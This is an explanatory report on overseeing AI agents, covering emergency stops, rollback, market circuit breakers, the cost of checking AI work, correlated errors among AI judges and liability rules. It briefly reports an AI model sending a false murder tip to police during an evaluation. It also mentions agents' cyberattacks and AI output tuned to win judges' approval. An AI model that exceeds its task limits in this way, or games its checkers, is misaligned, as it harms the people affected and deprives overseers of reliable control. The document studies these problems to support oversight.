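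Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause trouble. If the retailer's agent stops after cancelling its regular orders but before placing the replacements, the shelves will be empty. So the retailer needs a plan for what to do after a halt, such as returning to last week's orders.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials is a more forceful way to stop it, since suppliers will then refuse its new orders. This doesn't affect orders they have already accepted, and the retailer can't do it until someone or something has detected the fault. If several agents share credentials, the retailer must cut off all of them to stop one, which a manager may hesitate to do on a busy morning. The retailer can avoid this by giving each agent its own credentials.

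Services can also block the agents that use them. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which services could close if a "worm", a malicious message that agents pass on to one another, began to spread. But closing these channels would not stop agents that use their owners' logins.

An agent becomes harder to stop as more organisations become involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. A company that runs all the agents in a system can shut the system down. Companies that share a marketplace need agreed rules about who may stop what. The open internet has no central authority, so a retailer can stop its own agent but not the suppliers' agents already acting on its orders.

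Some people think humans should be left out of the first response. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a cyberattack in which the intruder moved between computer systems in 27 seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alert and cut off access. They propose software that would permit, change or block each action within a tenth of a second. They haven't built it, and an attack by a skilled intruder is a poor guide to how quickly a shopping error becomes serious. The speed is realistic, since the Aegis program in Nian and colleagues' study checked actions in about 8 milliseconds, but judging actions correctly that quickly is harder.

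### What can be undone?

Rollback, or reversing what an agent did, can reduce the loss after the agent has stopped. If suppliers cancelled two-thirds of the $450,000 in wrong orders without charge, the retailer would be left with $150,000 in wrong orders.

How much anyone can undo depends on what the agent affected. Software can restore an edited file from a saved copy, and Chan and colleagues cite a system by Patil and colleagues that returns a language model's working environment to an earlier state. That could repair the retailer's own records, but it wouldn't bring back a lorry that had left a supplier's warehouse. A supplier can cancel an order it hasn't shipped, and a bank can sometimes reverse a card payment. Nobody can recover a deleted file that has no backup, restore food that has spoiled in transit, or make a recipient forget a leaked medical record. Chan and colleagues give the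 example of a robot that injures someone, after which the most anyone can offer is compensation.

Undoing a harmful action also takes work. In 45 minutes, the purchasing agent would place 900 orders. If each took five minutes to cancel, the retailer's staff would need 75 hours, and suppliers would keep shipping in the meantime. A standard way to cancel a batch of orders automatically would help more than faster staff.

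Suppliers may not want a rollback mechanism. Chan and colleagues point out that merchants can't easily predict demand if customers' agents keep undoing orders. Easy reversals could also give developers and users less reason to supervise agents, because somebody else would pay for the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollback as a form of insurance, with a premium and a requirement that the user pay a share of each loss. For irreversible actions, they favour prevention or compensation.

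### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

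The company had told the model in advance not to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give personal data or send anything destructive. But it had not barred the model from submitting forms, so these limits did not cover the tip.

Anthropic told the police about its model's false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

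A simple spam filter at the receiving end stopped the tip, even though neither Anthropic nor the police knew there was a problem. If the tip had reached a detective, no rollback could have recovered the hours spent on it or undone its effect on the victim's family. The detector Anthropic describes for models escaping their test environments might not have helped, because typing into a public form doesn't look like an escape. As a blunter, preventive limit, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

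Records do little to stop harm if nobody reads them. In a letter about other incidents in Anthropic's tests, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

### Two crashes in the stock market

Stock exchanges have let software trade without human approval for decades, and two failures explain much of how they now control it.

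The first was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought many of the contracts and traded them quickly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the investor more than five hours.

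The 9% setting was a relative rate limit, so it loosened as trading became more frantic. A retailer could make the same mistake by limiting its agent to a share of all orders in a marketplace. If other agents malfunctioned and ordered more, the limit would rise too.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised and then began to recover. The Dow Jones index had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, but most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from recent values, including some at one cent. Trades closer to recent values stood, so someone who had sold at half the normal price had to accept the loss.

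On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router at the trading firm Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. No automatic mechanism stopped it. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old defective function there too. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. Cancelling trades afterwards didn't save the firm either, because the New York Stock Exchange did so in only six of the roughly 150 affected stocks.

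A federal rule already required the kind of control that Knight lacked. The Market Access Rule, which had been in force for about a year, obliges brokers to have automatic checks that block orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The rule did not prevent Knight's failure, but the SEC held the firm accountable afterward with a $12 million fine, in its first case under the rule.

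### How long the safeguards took

| Safeguard | What it does | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Halt all US share trading after a large fall in the market | One year after the crash of October 1987 |
| Pauses for single stocks | Stop trading in a share after a sudden price change | Five weeks after the Flash Crash for a trial version; nearly three years for the "limit up-limit down" system that replaced it |
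| Market Access Rule | Makes brokers check orders before sending them | 18 months from the SEC's proposal in January 2010 until most of it took effect |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Records orders in US shares and options from start to finish | Ten years from the SEC's proposal in May 2010 until brokers began reporting |

Trading limits were much quicker to build than the audit trail. A pause needs a price, a threshold and an exchange with the power to stop trading. Exchanges and thousands of brokers had to agree on the audit trail's formats, its costs and how it would protect personal data. The exchanges also replaced the first company they hired to build it.

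It was clear from the start that regulators needed better records, because they took almost five months to explain a crash that lasted about half an hour. But even a perfect audit trail only helps regulators explain a crash afterwards. The privacy dispute over the trail continued after it was running, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the trail.

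Controls on AI agents may take longer to put in place than those on trading software did. US share trading runs through a limited number of exchanges and registered brokers, all under one main regulator. Purchasing agents deal with shops, banks and suppliers in many countries, and no single body can order all of them to pause. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act relies on intermittent monitoring that doesn't equip regulators to intervene in agents' actions. However, a single retailer can limit its own agent without anyone else's agreement.

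### Do circuit breakers calm a market?

A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price is right and to find buyers. But if traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect.

The best-known example of a trading halt backfiring is from China in January 2016. A new system paused stock trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January the market hit the first limit soon after opening, then hit the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry before the market closed.

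The US market-wide breakers have wider gaps between their thresholds, which are falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the breakers had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. However, the exchanges were assessing their own system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted, so the pauses did not end the selling, though they may have made it more orderly.

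Pausing trading in single stocks has had mixed results. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, found in Nasdaq data that pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but afterwards prices moved more sharply and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth because they couldn't see current prices for some of the shares it held.

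This evidence concerns crowds of traders who react to one another. When a retailer halts its own faulty agent, no crowd can panic, so the case for a halt is stronger than on a stock exchange. The magnet effect could still occur in a marketplace where thousands of buying agents know that sales of a scarce product will stop at a certain point.

### Could AI speed up a financial crisis?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, argue that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in hours or minutes. In their account, when markets come under stress, a bank or fund can either keep its investments and lend as usual, which helps to calm the market, or sell and hoard cash. If others are going to sell, the first to do so loses least. An AI system that can analyse events and act faster than people therefore gives its owner an advantage, but when many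 firms use such systems, they can all sell at once.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb smaller market shocks better than people do, because it can quickly recognise that a fall in prices is temporary and buy. They worry more about severe shocks. Firms that train similar systems on similar data, or buy them from the same few suppliers, may respond in the same way, and systems that learn from one another's actions can coordinate on selling without anyone planning it.

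The argument is theoretical, and no AI-driven crisis has tested it. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 makes the concern about speed more credible. Customers themselves used phones and online banking to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next. The Flash Crash is partial evidence against the concern, because prices recovered within half an hour once buyers returned, though a failed bank can't recover the way a share price can.

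Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to have their own AI systems, so that they can understand how private firms' systems behave. They also propose linking the two directly. A supervisor could then ask several banks' systems how they would respond to a sudden fall in prices, and see whether they would all sell. During a crisis, the links could also show what was happening in real time. The test questions would be useful only if the systems' answers matched how they later acted with real money at stake.

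Their other main proposal is for central banks to arrange emergency lending that starts automatically when the market meets a set condition. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, which can take a weekend of meetings. Automatic lending, like the retailer's cap, would take effect without a meeting. The objection is that banks that can count on a rescue have less reason to avoid risk, and Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about rollbacks. A central bank could charge high interest or demand good collateral, but it would have to settle those terms and the triggering condition before it knew what kind of crisis it was facing.

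## Does checking AI work fall behind as AI does more of it?

A spending cap can stop a purchasing agent from buying too much, but somebody still has to check that it bought the right things. Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will fall behind AI work, because computing power keeps making AI work cheaper while checking takes experienced people's time. Their argument is strongest for work that only an expert can judge and whose mistakes take months to appear. It is weaker where a computer can do the checking, or where a company only needs to know how often its agents make mistakes. AI checkers can help, but different models often make the same mistakes, so adding more checkers helps less than one might expect.

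### The cost of a check

The retailer's purchasing agent places 20 orders a minute, or 1,200 an hour. If a clerk takes three minutes to compare an order with the stock records, checking an hour's orders takes 60 clerks a full hour. If the agent doubles its pace, the retailer needs 120 clerks.

At $30 an hour, 60 clerks cost $1,800 an hour, or $1.50 per order. The cost per order stays the same however many orders the agent places, so volume alone doesn't make checking unaffordable. Problems start when the retailer can't find enough people who know what to look for, or when nobody can tell for a long time whether an order was right. Catalini and colleagues include both problems in their formula for the cost of verifying a task:

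c_H = w × t_fb / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t_fb is the delay before the outcome is known, and S is the expert's experience. The delay may be milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running, or years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often judge the work before its outcome is known. A company will check a task only if c_H is below its verification budget, B, the most it will pay for the check.

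Suppose the agent chooses a replacement for a discontinued product, and the retailer will pay up to $250 to have the choice checked. The employee who checks it earns $400 a day and has an experience score of 4.

| Supplier | Delay before the truth shows | Cost of checking | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 2 days | $400 × 2 / 4 = $200 | Yes |
| Overseas, with slower delivery | 5 days | $400 × 5 / 4 = $500 | No |
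| Overseas, with signed test records | 2 days | $400 × 2 / 4 = $200 | Yes |

In the last row, the employee can judge the product before it arrives, using tamper-evident records of its origin and test results. Catalini and colleagues expect such records to make many more tasks affordable to check. But the records help only if they contain the relevant facts. A signed test report can show that a kettle is safe, but not that the retailer's customers will want it.

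The formula multiplies an employee's wage by the delay before the outcome is known, even though the employee doesn't spend all that time checking. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker remains responsible for the outcome until then. That may be reasonable for a venture capitalist, but it overstates the cost for an employee who does other work in the meantime. If a decision took 750 working days to prove right or wrong, the formula would put the cost of checking it at $75,000, even if the employee spent only an hour on it.

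### Four zones of work

The model compares the cost of checking a task, c_H, with the cost of automating it, c_A. In the simplest version, c_A = i / K_C, where i is the task's difficulty rank from 0 to 1 and K_C combines computing power with reusable knowledge. Agents take over a task when c_A falls below the human wage. Doubling K_C halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of checking it.

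These two comparisons sort work into four zones. The examples and numbers below are invented, for an economy with 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 35 tasks, such as matching invoices to orders | Runaway Risk Zone: 25 tasks, such as choosing a supplier for five years |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 15 tasks, such as repairing antique furniture | Pure Tacit Zone: 25 tasks, such as deciding what kind of shop to be |

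Suppose agents can do 60 tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 50, but only 35 tasks are in both groups. The "measurability gap" is 60 minus 50, or 10 tasks, and the "verifiable share" is the 35 tasks in both groups. The gap understates the danger, because agents can cheaply do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The gap is smaller than 25 because it also subtracts the 15 checkable tasks that agents can't do cheaply, but being able to check an antique repair doesn't help anyone check a supplier contract. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the Runaway Risk Zone, the tasks that agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to check, as the real source of danger.

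Now suppose computing becomes cheaper and agents can do 90 tasks, while people can still afford to check the same 50. If agents take over all 15 artisan tasks and 15 of the tacit ones, the safe zone grows from 35 to 50 and the risk zone from 25 to 40. Any further automation adds only unchecked work unless checking becomes cheaper too.

### Why would a company skip the checks?

A company can save money by leaving its agents unchecked even when this makes everyone else worse off. Suppose one order in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong order costs the retailer $500. The average loss is 50 cents per order, so a $1.50 check isn't worth it to the retailer. If each wrong order also costs suppliers and customers a combined $1,500, the total harm averages $2 per order, so the check would be worthwhile for society. But the retailer would pay the full cost of the check and receive only a quarter of the benefit.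 In the model, making companies liable for more of the harm raises the amount they will spend on checks.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a separate model, of people reading scientific papers, to show how checking can stop altogether. A reader can trust a paper, ignore it or check it. Suppose a correct finding is worth $100 to the reader, trusting a false one costs $100, and a check costs $20. The reader should check if the chance that the finding is correct is between 20% and 80%, ignore the paper if the chance is lower, and trust it if the chance is higher. If a check costs $50 or more, checking is never the best option. So as an agent becomes more reliable, its users may reasonably stop checking, and the remaining mistakes go unnoticed. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similarly abrupt switches in a model of workers deciding whether to give a task to AI and how much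 of the result to check.

Catalini and colleagues calculate the amount of harmful unchecked work, which they call a "Trojan Horse" externality, as follows:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work agents do, s_v is the share of that work people can afford to check, and τ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the agents pursue what people want. In the first version of the example, people can't check 25 of the agents' 60 tasks, or about 42%. If the agents do 1,000 units of work and τ is 0.9, about 42 units are both unchecked and misdirected. Those units use up real resources, and if they grow faster than useful output, measured output booms while people get less of what they want. The economists call this a "Hollow Economy".

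As a small precursor, they cite the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business whose pricing algorithm overvalued homes. But Zillow bore the losses itself and closed the business, so the case also shows that hidden errors can be discovered when they cost the company that made them money.

### Objections to the model

Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated the model to data. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given, and their graphs use illustrative numbers. The model can therefore show how a Hollow Economy might arise, but not how likely that is or when it would happen.

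The model's pessimism also comes partly from how it counts output. Agents' work adds to production only if people can afford to check it, so a correct order that is too expensive to check adds nothing, even though in reality the goods would still reach the shelf and sell. A version that counted correct but unchecked work would produce a less hollow economy from the same assumptions.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked many of the paper's ideas but wondered in *Import AI 447* whether it was "theory slop" (Clark, 2026). He wrote that parts of it read like AI-generated text, and that the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument. The paper's acknowledgements thank four AI systems, though Clark conceded that there was no real way to know how much they had written. His doubts are a reason to check the equations carefully, but they don't show that any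 equation is wrong.

*Theory Slop*, a blog post also drafted with AI help, makes more specific objections. One is that an AI as capable as the paper assumes wouldn't need people to check its work. This is somewhat persuasive for factual questions, since improvements that help a model do a task should also help it check the result. It is less persuasive for checking whether the work is what the company wanted, because a very capable agent can still misunderstand its instructions or pursue a different goal.

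The post also points out that lawyers, doctors and engineers must sign off on work and can lose their careers if they do so carelessly, so skipping checks is not rational for them. Catalini and colleagues partly agree, since they expect companies to hire expert checkers wherever failure is expensive for the company. But no licensed professional signs off on most purchasing, bookkeeping and customer service, so the objection removes only some work from the Runaway Risk Zone.

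### Scarce experts and missing juniors

In the formula, doubling a checker's experience halves the cost of a check if the wage stays the same. But experienced people usually earn more. Catalini and colleagues consider a case where the wage grows as a power of experience. If the power is 1.5, someone with four times the experience checks the work four times as fast but earns eight times as much, because 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. Each check then costs twice as much, so the cost for the replacement product would rise from $200 to $400, which exceeds the $250 budget.

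If the power were 0.5, the same expert would earn only twice as much and each check would cost half as much. The result depends on this power, which the economists assumed and nobody has measured for this kind of work.

They also worry about where future experts will come from. People learn to spot mistakes partly by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simple version of the model, experience settles at a level given by

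S = (T_m + T_sim) / d

where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the share they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose 10% of their experience each year, S settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If agents take over half of the routine work, S falls to 2.5 and, at a fixed wage, every check costs twice as much. To restore S to 5, people would have to spend a quarter of their time on practice.

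These two results are hard to reconcile. If wages grow as experience to the power 1.5, halving everyone's experience makes each check about 30% cheaper, even though it was supposed to make checking harder. Wages would probably rise as experts became scarce, and a novice would miss more mistakes. Catalini and colleagues mention the scarcity effect, but their formula includes neither that effect nor the number of mistakes a check misses.

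The best evidence on juniors is about their employment. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly helps people do their work. This is consistent with a shrinking supply of future checkers, but it will take years to find out whether today's juniors become worse at spotting mistakes.

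The paper's main remedy is simulated practice, like a pilot's training in a flight simulator. It accepts that this practice can't take people beyond the limits of current knowledge, because agents could automate any task that a simulator reproduced perfectly. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini also advises juniors to use AI to build things, find the flaws and try again. *Theory Slop* objects that people also learn a profession's norms on the job, and how to act under uncertainty and answer for their mistakes.

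People can learn to oversee more work. One of the paper's authors, writing in Herald Business, cites the economist James Bessen's research on weaving. By the early 1900s a typical American weaver tended 18 automatic looms and produced 50 times as much cloth as a weaver in earlier generations. Spending on each weaver's training had risen from $47 to $162, and Bessen attributes 62% of the productivity growth between the power loom and the era of automation to workers' skill, especially at monitoring more machines. But some mistakes in AI work, such as choosing a bad supplier, may go unnoticed for a year, whereas a weaver could see a broken thread almost at once.

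### How far does random sampling go?

The retailer doesn't need 60 clerks if it only wants to know how often its agent makes mistakes. Suppose clerks check 1,000 randomly chosen orders, which takes 50 hours, and find 10 wrong. The true error rate is then probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%, whether the agent placed 100,000 orders or 100 million. This weakens the claim that oversight must fall behind, since measuring an error rate doesn't take longer when the agent does more work.

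A sample can also reveal fairly rare mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the clerks have a 63% chance of catching at least one error in 1,000 random checks (1 − 0.999^1,000). With 3,000 checks, the chance rises to 95%.

But sampling leaves most of the mistakes uncorrected. In a ten-hour day the agent places 12,000 orders, and at that error rate about 12 are wrong. Checking a sample of 1,000 catches one of them on average. If the agent doubles its pace, checking the same number still catches about one, and about 23 wrong orders go out instead of 11. Unless the retailer used what it learned from the sample to fix the agent, its losses would keep growing with the number of orders.

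Rare disasters are even harder to catch. If one order in a million is ruinous, 1,000 checks have only a 0.1% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, clerks would need to check about 3 million orders, or 250 days of the agent's orders. The retailer can improve its odds by checking every unusually large order and sampling the rest, but only if the dangerous orders look unusual.

Sampling also works poorly when someone needs assurance that a particular piece of work has no mistakes. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims in an AI-written document a person must check before trusting all of it. Suppose half of all documents are free of errors and the other half each contain two false claims. To be 80% sure that a document is free of errors, the checker must examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find no errors. To be 90% sure, the checker must examine 7 out of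 10, or 53 out of 80. A retailer could monitor millions of small orders with a sample of fixed size, but the work of approving a contract would grow with its length.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

Some results are very hard to produce but easy to check. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody could read that much, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after Alpöge released it, following several independent checks. A person still has to confirm that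 the formal statement in any such proof matches the conjecture, but that is far less to read than the proof.

Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and contrast it with cases like thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before anyone could verify its long-term side effects. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a good automatic checker must be accurate, cheap to run, and hard for an AI to game, and that such checkers exist only in formal areas such as proofs, computer programs and the rules of games. Elsewhere, companies rely on human raters or AI judges. An AI trained hard enough to get their approval will eventually learn to produce wrong answers that they accept.

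Software can use formal rules to check part of a purchase, such as whether the price, quantity and product number on an order match the request, but no rule defines what the shop needs. Catalini told Farsight that software development is automated first because programmers get feedback quickly and already have many automatic tests. He expects better measurement to let AI do work such as legal due diligence and medical triage. The same measurements might make that work easier to check, which would slow the growth of the Runaway Risk Zone.

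Even perfect checks leave some human work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides human effort into specifying what is new about a task and checking the result. Automatic checks reduce the second part, but someone still has to decide what the right result would look like, so human effort keeps growing in proportion to the amount of new work. Catalini and colleagues are more hopeful. They think people can safely use an agent without fully specifying a task if they can verify the outcome. That is true of a proof, where the question is already fixed, but the retailer's manager can find out that an order is wrong without learning what to order instead.

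### Can AI check AI?

Companies short of human checkers can have one AI system check another. Human checkers aren't always very good. In Anthropic's test, its automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers refused.

AI checks can also be cheap. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that compares ten attempts at a long task and selects the best one. This costs $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. At $30 an hour, $1.44 would pay for less than three minutes of a clerk's time.

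In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company uses whichever checker is cheaper, and the cost of an AI checker falls towards zero as computing power grows. More and more work then appears to be verified, but the agent and its checker may miss the same errors. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports Catalini's warning that this creates a false sense of confidence.

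If the purchasing agent gets one order in 100 wrong and an AI checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, one order in 1,000 goes through with a mistake. A second checker that also missed a tenth of the mistakes, independently of the first, would reduce that to one in 10,000. A second checker that missed exactly the same mistakes as the first would add no protection, though the retailer would still have to pay for it.

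*Theory Slop* points out that some of the economists' evidence concerns models trained on other models' output, not models checking each other's work. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. People would probably also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

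Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had built the models. When models graded one another, each judge gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A company that switches to a better checking model may therefore catch more mistakes overall, but a larger share of the mistakes it misses may be ones the checker would also make.

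Adding more AI judges doesn't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Using a different kind of AI may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", another type of AI judge. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

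These studies support the economists' concern about shared blind spots, but they don't show that the problem is as large as the economists assume. When AI does the checking, their model multiplies the rate at which agents drift from human intentions by a penalty "much greater than 1." Nobody has estimated that penalty, and quizzes are only indirect evidence about purchasing or bookkeeping.

### Making AI checks more independent

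A checker that draws on different evidence may catch errors that another model would miss. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes finding the approvals where a panel of AI judges is most likely to share an error and checking those against outside evidence. For the retailer, that could mean comparing an order with last month's sales.

The value of outside evidence depends on how much weight it gets. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate, but only on close votes, where a single vote could change the result. In the main test, 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on questions that weren't close. If six AI judges approve an order for snow shovels in June, a seventh vote based on sales data can't block it. The retailer would do better to send the order to a person whenever the sales data don't support it, although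 it would then have to deal with more false alarms.

Another approach is to look for contradictions. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, a model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, so a checker can detect the error without knowing the right answer. This approach won't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

Having one AI check another's work doesn't always save money. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one AI extract figures from companies' financial statements and another review these drafts. When the reviewer was told how often the drafts were wrong, it almost always checked either every figure or none. In one comparison, having a cheaper model write the drafts and a reviewer check them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model do the work alone. Neither method let an error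 through, but the test used only 20 sets of documents, too few to show which was more reliable.

To know whether an AI checker works, a company needs some answers that people have verified independently. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, calculate how many such answers a team needs before it can responsibly choose between an AI's original work and an AI reviewer's version. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when an AI checker combined with some human checks measures an agent's accuracy more cheaply than human checks alone. Higher human wages strengthen the case for using the AI checker, but a checker that is too inaccurate isn't worth using at any wage.

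The limit depends on θ(1 − θ), where θ is the agent's accuracy. This product is 0.09 for an agent that is right 90% of the time and about 0.001 for one that is right 99.9% of the time. An AI checker that helps measure a less accurate agent's error rate may therefore be too noisy to measure a more accurate one's.

The retailer could have an AI check every order and use its clerks' 50 hours to check the AI. The clerks would have to review a sample that includes orders the AI approved as well as ones it flagged, because otherwise they would never see the mistakes it shares with the purchasing agent.

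## Who pays for the harm, and does that make companies careful?

The retailer will pay clerks to check its purchasing agent's orders only if it expects mistakes to cost it more than the clerks do. That depends partly on whether the law makes the retailer, the software vendor or the victim pay for the mistakes. Courts have been unreceptive to companies that blame their software, but companies still have little reason to prevent harm they don't expect to pay for. New EU rules don't cover most purely financial losses, and insurers don't yet have enough data to price AI risks well. California, which is suing OpenAI over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, alleges that it couldn't get a full list of similar incidents.

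### Three liability rules

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Product liability is mostly strict liability for the makers of defective products. The maker of an AI agent is usually the developer or vendor, not the deployer.

Suppose that without any checks, the purchasing agent's mistakes would cost suppliers and customers $100,000 a year. The figures below are invented.

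| Retailer's spending on checks | Remaining harm to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| $40,000 | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| $60,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |

The total cost is lowest when the retailer spends $40,000 on checks. Under strict liability, the retailer pays for the checks and the remaining harm, so spending $40,000 is also cheapest for the retailer. A negligence rule can lead to the same spending. If a court would consider $40,000 of checks reasonable, the retailer can spend that much and owe nothing for the remaining $25,000 of harm, which the victims bear.

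Negligence works less well if the court misjudges how much checking is reasonable. If the court would accept $20,000 of checks, the retailer has no reason to spend more. Courts can often look to an industry's usual practice, but businesses have barely begun to develop one for agents. Negligence also gives the retailer little reason to limit how much it uses the agent. If the retailer doubles the agent's orders and checks them just as carefully, outsiders bear twice as much harm and the retailer still owes nothing.

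Product liability makes the software vendor pay for the harm, and the vendor is the company best placed to fix the software. A $500,000 improvement that prevents $5,000 of harm at each of the vendor's 1,000 customers would prevent $5 million in total, but no single customer would pay for it. But a customer that expects the vendor to pay for harm may do less checking of its own.

A deployer can't easily escape a negligence claim by arguing that its agent was unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, even if it couldn't foresee exactly how the harm would happen. Published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm easier to foresee. In their view, a responsible director therefore could not approve an agent without some way to limit and withdraw its authority. They add that directors may be responsible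 even for agents that employees use without permission, because directors are supposed to inform themselves about the company's affairs.

Whether deployers should face strict liability is unsettled. Blycha and colleagues warn that if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk, strict liability could stop them from using agents at all. That is a good reason to introduce strict liability gradually, though a company that can't afford to pay for the harm its agent causes probably shouldn't be running the agent.

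### Paying for half the harm

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to check too little when other people bear part of the harm. The same invented figures illustrate this by comparing $40,000 of checks with $20,000:

- **If the retailer pays for all of the harm:** $40,000 + $25,000 = $65,000, which beats $20,000 + $50,000 = $70,000.
- **If it pays for half:** $40,000 + $12,500 = $52,500, which loses to $20,000 + $25,000 = $45,000.

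The retailer that pays for half the harm therefore halves its checks, and the harm to others doubles from $25,000 to $50,000. If it expected to pay for only 30% of the harm, its cheapest choice would be to run no checks.

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay for rare but very large losses, so that careful companies don't lose business to reckless ones. This part of their argument depends only on the standard assumption that companies try to keep costs down, not on their cost-curve model.

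Contracts often reduce the share of the harm that a company pays for. In the retailer's case, 15 minutes of wrong orders cost $150,000. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the retailer pays $2,000 a month, it can recover at most $24,000 and bears at least $126,000 of the loss. The vendor would pay at most 16% of the loss, even though only the vendor can fix the model's instructions for all its customers.

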